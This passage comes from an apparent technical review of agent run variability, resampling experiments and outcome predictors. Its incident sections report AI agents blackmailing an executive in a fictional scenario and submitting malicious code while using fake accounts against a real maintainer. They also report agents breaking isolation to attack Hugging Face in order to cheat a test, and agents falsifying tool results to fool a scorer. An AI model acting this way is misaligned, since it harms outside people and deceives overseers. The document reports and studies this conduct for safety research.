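where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent solves a task in five of ten attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and only one consists entirely of successes. The task therefore contributes 1/252, or 0.4%, to pass^5. It contributes 99.6% to pass@5, because only one choice consists entirely of failures. Even a task that the agent solves nine times out of ten contributes just 50% to pass^5.

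The table compares the measured results for two agents with two hypothetical extremes. In one, the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and luck determines the result of each attempt. In the other, the task alone determines the result, so every attempt at a given task ends the same way.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
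| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same average, only luck matters | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Same average, only the task matters | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Same average, only luck matters | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |
| Same average, only the task matters | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

Both agents fall between the extremes. Knowing the task helps a great deal in predicting the outcome, even when the agent takes a different route each time. But if each task were attempted five times, DeepSWE-preview would have mixed results on about 37% of tasks, and Devstral-2 on about 27%. For those tasks, a forecaster would need some information about the particular run.

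The variation also makes agents harder to compare. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a real improvement of two points requires about nine passes through the tasks for each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point requires 36. Developers often report a single pass, so a reported gain of two or three points may be luck.

### Whether failures are consistent

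After a failed run, a developer may want to know whether the agent would fail in the same way again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied this by dividing a model's error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error is also 4. The researchers define

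error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where both totals cover all the questions. The first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

The exact calculation depends on the task. In a multiple-choice test, the models gave a probability for each option, and the researchers mainly used

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f).

Here y gives the correct option a probability of 1, f is the set of probabilities the model gives in one run, and f̄ is a kind of average of these over many runs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias part and the second is the variance. Two other definitions gave similar results.

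For coding tasks, the researchers scored each automated test as 1 if the agent's code passed and 0 if it failed. If the code passes a particular test in a fraction p of runs, the average score is p and the target is 1, so

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), error = 1 − p.

Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p, which is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test the agent has just failed. An agent that improves from passing a test half the time to passing it 90% of the time therefore becomes more incoherent on that test, from 0.5 to 0.9, while its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

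Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from several 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The questions covered science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety. On questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their errors. The researchers call this their most robust finding.

Hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and varied mistakes, so difficulty might explain the correlation. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests instead that on many questions a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model is answering.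 The experiment does not rule this out. The correlation is still useful for forecasting how consistent results will be, whatever its cause.

The cause does matter to anyone who hopes to make a model more consistent by shortening its reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly in most cases, so length alone does not seem to be the problem. A run that is unusually long for its question may be a sign that the model is struggling.

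The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made less incoherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers acknowledge that this trend is noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these transformers grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

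RobertM (2026, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*) criticised the researchers for emphasising cases where larger models were more incoherent. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as size increased on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", because readers would take it to mean confused or aimless behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever errs, yet counts as almost completely incoherent. The formula for coding tests supports this objection, since an agent can get a higher incoherence score simply by succeeding more often.

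The researchers accepted part of the criticism. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of them agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised summary by Hägele and colleagues describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

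Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the measure. In his view, the question is what a very capable model's remaining failures will look like, however rare they are. He would prefer a model whose errors are mostly variance, because any goal it wrongly pursued would be less likely to persist over time or across copies. He also argued that two of the three main comparisons show incoherence rising with intelligence: the experiment with small transformers and a survey in which people rated the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI systems. Neither measures how the errors of deployed language models change with size.

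Averaging reduces errors that consist mostly of variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With groups of size E, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if bias and variance contribute equally to the error at first, averaging four answers reduces the total error by 37.5% and lowers the incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent cannot average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so this method works best for answers and for plans that the agent has not yet carried out.

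RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about a model that hides its aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model's errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers did not want. RobertM replies that the model could appear friendly while anyone was measuring it, so its errors in tests might look like ordinary incoherence. Both could be right, since a hidden aim would produce consistent errors only in the runs where the model acted on it. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can measure about hidden aims.

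## Experiments that restart a run from a chosen point

Repeating a whole run shows how often the outcome changes, but not which step changes it. To find that step, researchers can restart the run partway through. This method, known as resampling, works as follows for a chain of thought:

1. Cut the text just before a chosen sentence and discard the rest.
2. Let the model continue from the cut many times, say 100, at a temperature above zero so that the continuations differ.
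3. Record how each continuation ends.
4. Restore the chosen sentence, cut the text just after it, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Compare the two distributions of outcomes.

Suppose the agent working on auth.ts has read both files and is about to write "The expiry check is wrong". Of 100 continuations that start before this sentence, 52 end with all the tests passing. Of 100 that start after it, 81 do. The sentence seems to raise the chance of success by about 29 percentage points. Random variation alone moves each share by four or five points, so 29 points is a clear effect, but a difference of three points could easily be luck.

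The original trajectory could not show this, because it contains only one outcome. Resampling can identify causes because both sets of continuations share the same model and earlier text. But it still requires simulation, since each continuation has to be run.

### Which sentences lead to blackmail

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether the reasons a model gives for an action cause it. In their main scenario, which is fictional, a model that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. Their reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and someone who read a single trace like this would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself.

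The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the endings into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. The basic measure of a sentence's importance is

importance(Sᵢ) = D(outcomes without Sᵢ ‖ outcomes with Sᵢ),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities. "Without Sᵢ" refers to continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in that place.

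By this measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important, partly because models repeat themselves. If a remark about survival is removed, the model may make a similar one three sentences later, which hides the effect of the removal. The researchers therefore removed the idea each time it returned, and counted how many removals it took before the idea stopped returning. They call this count the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appeared anywhere after the cut.

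In all four models, self-preservation statements were the least resilient kind of sentence and stopped reappearing after about one to four removals. Their importance by the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible outcomes, a sentence whose removal moved the chance of blackmail from 60% to 63% would have a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email Kyle, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more after-the-fact justifications than causes.

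The result for planning may come partly from the measure itself, because a continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat to him. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can blackmail someone without ever writing about its own survival. But the experiment removes only sentences, so it would not remove a tendency toward self-preservation that operates inside the model's forward passes.

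The researchers also compared two ways of changing a chain of thought. One is to insert a sentence that is handwritten or copied from another trace. The other is to resample until the model itself writes a sentence with the desired meaning, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Inserted sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences the model wrote in context had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail traces, about a quarter of the inserted sentences had no effect on the nearby text, compared with 11% of the model's own sentences. An experimenter who edits a record by hand may therefore underestimate how much its content affects the model's behaviour.

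### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

Resampling can also detect an influence that appears nowhere in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each of these, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

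They then copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt that had no hint and had the model finish from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. As they included more sentences, the model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often, without the sudden jump that would be expected if the hint had worked through one faulty step. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

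The transplanted sentences affected a model that had never seen the hint, so part of the hint's influence must have passed into the text. Yet no single sentence would have alerted a reader to it. The researchers selected questions on which the hint worked and traces that concealed it, so the experiment shows how this influence can operate but not how common it is.

### The cost of restarting everywhere

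Resampling every sentence of a trace requires a lot of computation. Take a trace of 100 sentences, with 100 continuations from before each sentence, and suppose that each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. The model then has to write

100 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 505,000 sentences,

which is 5,050 times the length of the original. At 20 tokens per sentence, the original has 2,000 tokens and the continuations have about 10 million. Eighty traces of this length, the number in the blackmail study, would require about 800 million tokens, not counting the extra work of measuring resilience.

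The amount of text to generate grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace of 1,000 sentences needs about 100 times as much as one of 100. Reducing the standard error of a share near 50% from five percentage points to one also takes 2,500 continuations instead of 100. But the continuations don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware they can all run at once and finish in about the time of a single run.

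Researchers can reduce the computation needed by restarting from fewer points or by continuing only once from each. Macar and colleagues continued once from each point in a study of how the model Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, continued once from every sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. For a trace of 100 sentences, this means generating about 50 times as much text as the original trace. They found, for instance, that remarks describing the applicant as overqualified made the model more likely to refuse an interview. The method measures the average effect of a type of remark, but it cannot identify the decisive sentence in a particular trace.

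For an agent with tools, each continuation also needs its own copy of the environment, which is impossible if the environment includes other people.

### How the probable answer shifts during reasoning

Instead of measuring the effect of each sentence, researchers can follow the likely outcome through the whole trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define

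pₖ(a) = the probability that the final answer will be a, given the question and the first k tokens of reasoning.

They estimate pₖ at selected points by sampling continuations from each. The sequence of these distributions is the answer-distribution trajectory. In one of their examples, 12 is the most probable answer at first, but then its probability falls as that of 18 rises.

Earlier research often tracked only the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy:

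H(pₖ) = −Σₐ pₖ(a) ln pₖ(a).

Suppose the answer 12 has a probability of 80% and 18 has 20%, and the probabilities later swap. The entropy is 0.50 both times, so comparing the entropies would not show that the favoured answer had changed.

The trajectory also distinguishes three kinds of trace that end in a wrong answer. In the first, the right answer was never the most probable. In the second, it was the most probable for a while and then lost its lead, so further reasoning did harm. In the third, it was still the most probable at the end of the reasoning, but the model happened to give another answer. Restarting a trace of the third kind from its last sentence would usually produce the right answer, whereas restarting one of the second kind after the right answer had lost its lead would usually fail again.

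Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied the method to 16 open models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Models with similar accuracy often differed in how they reached their answers. Traces from the same model on the same question set also varied a lot. The researchers report that about two-thirds of the variance in the number of answers still in contention remained after accounting for the model and the question set, so knowing only those two things would do little to help someone predict how a particular trace would develop.

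Another of their measures is the commitment point, after which one answer's probability stays above some threshold, such as 80%, until the reasoning ends. It indicates when the outcome became settled, but researchers can identify it only in hindsight, because an answer that reaches 80% may later fall below it. The method also requires answers that a program can sort into distinct options. A long agent run can end in too many ways for this unless the researcher first groups the outcomes into a few categories, such as whether the agent caused harm.

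### Replaying an attack on a software project

Investigators have used restarts to study a real incident. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

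In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The transcripts alone left the cause unclear. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so it might have stopped if it had seen better evidence that they were real. The task was also very hard, and in some runs faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent to avoid deceiving people outside the exercise.

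The original runs do not provide a reliable rate either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). But these runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe how the institute replayed the worst case. They made use of compaction, a routine part of long runs in which a summary of the work so far replaces the full text. The procedure was as follows:

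1. They took the original transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and compacted it into a summary.
2. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise and that the attack would affect real people.
4. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. A second model, with no access to the internet, wrote plausible replies to its tool requests.
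5. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

Each model had 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on in steps of two up to 16, for a total of 225. A continuation counted as an attack if the model prepared for, attempted or completed a harmful action against the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise, but it went on with the attack in every continuation, even with all 16. A missing fact about the maintainer therefore cannot fully explain the attack. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack made a large difference, reducing attacks to 3 of 25 continuations, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

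These results also suggest that developers can't reliably predict an agent's conduct by describing a situation and asking the model whether the action would be acceptable. Mythos 5's answers would have been misleading. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

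Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. It made such arguments more often than the other models tested.

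The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, the model's answers more often described the maintainer as simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. A separate model rated the tool results as evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 continuations, and as evidence for one in a single continuation.

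The design may still understate how much the clarifications mattered. The summary contained the model's own list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. In the blackmail traces, planning sentences had more effect than statements of motive, and handwritten insertions had little effect. Here too, the model may have followed its plan and disregarded facts that did not fit it. Deleting the list and keeping the clarifications would help test this.

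### What the replayed rate measures

An attack in every continuation does not mean that Mythos 5 attacks in every run. The replays began after the model had already chosen its target and prepared the code, so they estimate the chance of an attack given that history. The overall chance also depends on how often a run reaches such a point:

P(attack by this route) = P(reaching the point) × P(attack | reaching the point).

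If one run in 43 reached it and every continuation then ended in an attack, the overall rate would be about 2%.

The first factor is usually much harder to estimate before an incident. The institute knew where to restart because it had already seen what followed. A tester without that knowledge who ran the agent from the beginning would need about 130 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 43 runs, and far more for much rarer events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. These figures give an idea of how much material may surround one useful restart point, but they are not a rate per opportunity, because the search deliberately covered many transcripts in which no such incident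 could have happened.

Testers can also invent restart points. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each opening with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking exercise. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated when it did not |
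|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

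The incident was therefore not peculiar to one transcript or one model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had rates of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be difficult, so its rate might rise in an easier scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because about three-quarters of its runs reached the limit on text length before the test was due to end.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, and Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays of the original incident. The institute is not confident that better training explains this, because the newer models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

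They agree that the conduct was serious and that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises the company's verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty.

### How faithful the rebuilt environment is

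The reliability of a replay depends on how accurately the simulator imitates the real environment. The simulator can reuse a recorded reply when the agent repeats a request from the original run, but it must generate a reply to anything new, and the continuation may then develop in a way that it never would have in reality. The institute's replays also had no human maintainer, so they show how often a model would try to deceive one but not how often it would succeed.

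Replays are particularly hard to interpret when they test whether an agent would harm real people. The summary stated that the maintainer was real, but the maintainer in the replay was simulated, so a model that noticed this could attack knowing that it would harm no one. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of the replays whether its tool results were simulated, which supports the researchers' view that suspicion of a simulation does not explain its behaviour.

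GPT-6 Astra was much harder to convince that the simulation was real. In the 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replays, and its rate of 32% in the table is difficult to interpret. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions, but it might act differently on the real internet. A simulator that is realistic enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

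Restarting from a summary also changes the run because the summary leaves out most of the original model's record of its own work. This is a realistic situation for an agent, since long runs go through compaction anyway, but it does not exactly reproduce the moment before the attack.

### An incident that investigators could not replay

Investigators of another incident in July 2026 were limited because they could not restart the agents. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and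 collaboration*.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The investigators could not run this model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore had to rely on a record of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was far too much for people to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

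The agents gave many reasons in the transcripts for joining the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but wrote that it would help the group find a way to cheat on the test. They also wrote that they wanted to help the other agents. The blackmail study gives reason to doubt that such statements cause the behaviour. Researchers could have tested this by removing the statements one at a time and resampling to see whether the agents still joined in.

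It could also have tested the role of the tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the route the test requires. Wijk and colleagues think these impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the messages. This is plausible, and the institute suspected a similar effect in its own incident. To measure it, one could restart the same agents with tasks they were able to solve.

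At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. The agents read each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and this figure can't be treated as a rate from hundreds of repetitions. Participation rose steeply after one agent confirmed that an attack method worked. If that attempt had failed, many of the others might never have joined, and we can't tell from a single incident how likely that was.

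A replay would have been difficult even with access to the model. Investigators could restart one agent and show it the recorded messages, but as soon as it wrote something different, the record would contain no replies to the new text, and they would have to run the other agents as well. The transcripts are also long, so 100 continuations of two million tokens each, from one point in one run, would take 200 million tokens.

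In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the tool results while experimenting with ways to deceive an automated scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones. A replay that used a falsified result would start from a situation that had never existed.

According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. METR also asks for complete transcripts or environments so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

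## Attempts to predict a run's outcome before it ends

Restarting an agent many times from its fifth step shows how likely it is to succeed from there, but requires running every continuation. A faster predictor would estimate the chance of success from the first five steps alone. If such predictors worked well, the second half of the claim would be wrong about outcomes, even if nobody could predict the agent's exact actions.

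Most studies of such predictors report AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a predictor that always ranks failures above successes scores 1.0.

### Signals in the first few steps

Many of these predictors are probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A typical probe takes the activations h at one token, multiplies each by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

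p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

This takes almost no computation compared with running the model, so an accurate probe would be a genuine shortcut.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would comply with a harmful request, such as explaining how to smuggle drugs across a border. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and used an automatic judge to label the answer safe or unsafe. The probe had to predict the label from the activations at the cut.

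The table compares predictors for one of the smaller models on three sets of requests. Each score is an F1 score, which combines the share of answers predicted to be safe that were safe with the share of safe answers that the predictor found. A perfect score is 100.

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the right overall rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
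| GPT-4.1-nano, from the text of the reasoning | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Probe, from the activations | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The text can mislead because a model may write in its chain of thought that a request is illegal and then fulfil it. On a sample of 60 cases, graduate students and the larger GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe. The probe's advantage was less clear for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, where a text classifier equalled or beat it on a measure that covers all possible thresholds. The probe could also use activations after 20 sentences of reasoning to predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later.

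Coding agents provide a longer test. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 programming tasks, using the open models Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They ran the project's tests on every version of the program that the agent produced. Probes could tell from the activations whether the current version was correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the program would be correct some number of steps later. These are the approximate results for Laguna-XS.2 on two benchmarks:

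| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the activations represent programs the agent has yet to write, up to about 25 steps ahead. But the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program may often be unchanged 25 steps later. Part of the result could therefore come from the probe detecting the condition of the current program, not a future one.

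*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to spot runs that seemed likely to fail and abandon them. Its agents were small models, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, that crafted items in the text game TextCraft or shopped in the WebShop environment. After one round, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 by the third.

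The probes checked each run after each of the first six rounds. A successful run has to pass every check, so two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass only 96%. The researchers therefore chose the thresholds jointly. With a target of keeping 90% of the successful runs, they saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. For a stricter guarantee, 95% confidence of keeping at least 99% of successes, one needs at least 299 successful test runs, all of which pass every check.

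Users of commercial models usually can't see the activations. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, used externally observable signals such as repeated actions, error messages and how much an agent's plans varied when they queried it several times at the same point. For five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.85 on two sets of web tasks. But their target was easier to predict than the final outcome, because they labelled a failed run as failing only from its first serious uncorrected mistake. The predictor could therefore score well by detecting a mistake that had already happened.

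### Agents that change direction

Prediction worked much less well on long research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion weights on difficult questions that required searching the web, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty, including perplexity, from the token probabilities.

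Stated confidence at the last step distinguished failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. No measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through the run, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Classifiers that combined all five measures did no better than confidence alone. The agents were also very overconfident. Their stated confidence averaged 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

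The wording of the question does not seem to explain this. In the main experiment, the researchers asked how likely the next step was to find useful information. They also tested one of the models with two versions that asked how likely the final answer was to be right, and its confidence was again uninformative until late in the run.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence fell from 70% to 65%. It switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, at 60%, and then combined the clues, at 55%. The combined search led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and the agent's confidence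 rose to 95% as it confirmed the answer. The agent was therefore least confident at the search that worked, and its earlier figures were for approaches it later dropped.

The researchers detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, the benchmark in the example, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. The true number is probably higher, since the method missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found.

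Difficult questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence. To check this, the researchers divided the BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts succeeded. They then measured AUROC just before the last switch and five steps after it.

| Questions | Before the last switch | Five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.54 | 0.82 |
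| Easy | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but it is less certain that switching does. The last switch is known only after the run ends, and five steps after it the agent is closer to its answer, so its confidence might have become more informative even without the switch.

Results from coding tasks provide some support for their explanation. On command-line tasks, agents switched approach in 50% of runs, and the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that a coding agent is more committed to its early decisions because its edits remain in the files, whereas a search makes no lasting changes. They also found that an agent's stated confidence can fail to reflect early evidence about the outcome. When they used a second model to detect repeated failed searches, its AUROC was 0.68 halfway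 through, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence on the same runs.

### How a predictor that never sees the run can score 0.90

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in which runs they compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from the Django project. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could ignore the run and always give a failure risk of 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

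Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor earns a point for each pair in which the failure has the higher risk and half a point for each tie.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
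| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The predictor's AUROC is 0.90 over all the runs and exactly 0.50 within each task. It would help someone choose which task to give the agent, but not decide whether to interrupt a particular attempt.

In general, the overall or pooled score is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks),

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. (If the data cover several models, both runs must come from the same model too.) In the example w is 18%, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For Laguna-XS.2's ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, it is about 0.07%. If a predictor went from guessing to perfection within every task and nothing else changed, its pooled score would rise by only about 0.0003.

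Difficulty has such a large effect because agents succeed or fail consistently on most tasks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never. So for 70% of the tasks, knowing the task was enough to predict the result of every attempt.

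The same problem affects predictions about mathematical reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published type of probe that predicts from the first few tokens whether an answer will be correct. It scored 0.849 across problems after four tokens, but 0.496 when Bulut compared attempts at the same problem. The next table compares these results with those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues for 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models.

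| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: only how often the model fails at the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Coding: the first 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Coding: the first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Coding: the first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Coding: the first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
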